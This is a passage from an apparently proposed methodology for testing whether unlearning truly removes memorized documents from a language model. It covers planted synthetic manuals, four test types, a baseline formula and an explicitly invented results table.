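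The documents can be harmless. Researchers could write maintenance manuals for an invented machine, with made-up parts, settings and safety limits, and add several copies to a model's pretraining data. They could also add separate articles that mention some of the same facts in other words. For the composition task, the model would have to work out a service procedure for a variant of the machine that no manual describes. To check the results on text that a model memorized naturally, researchers could use old radio manuals that many websites host. Harmless documents would not show how alignment training affects memorized harmful ones, so researchers would still need a smaller test on real extremist or hazardous documents, under controlled access.

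As in MUSE, a comparison model that never saw the documents would provide a baseline:

share kept = (score after removal − comparison score) / (score before removal − comparison score)

The next table uses invented results to show how a safeguard could look successful on questions alone.

| Measure | Before removal | Comparison model | After removal | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 80% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
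| Paraphrase | 70% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Question answering | 85% | 25% | 31% | 10% |
| New composition | 60% | 20% | 28% | 20% |

A developer who ran only the question test would conclude that the model had lost nearly all its knowledge of the subject, even though it could still recite most of the manuals.

Researchers could use the same documents to test whether fine-tuning restores old memories or teaches new ones, by fine-tuning the model on half of the manuals and testing whether it recites the other half. A model originally trained without any of the manuals could not begin reciting the held-out half, apart from stock phrases that appear in both halves. If an unlearned model began to recite other passages from the held-out half, those passages must have survived in its weights. Repeating all four tests on a 4-bit copy would show whether compression affects recitation and knowledge differently.
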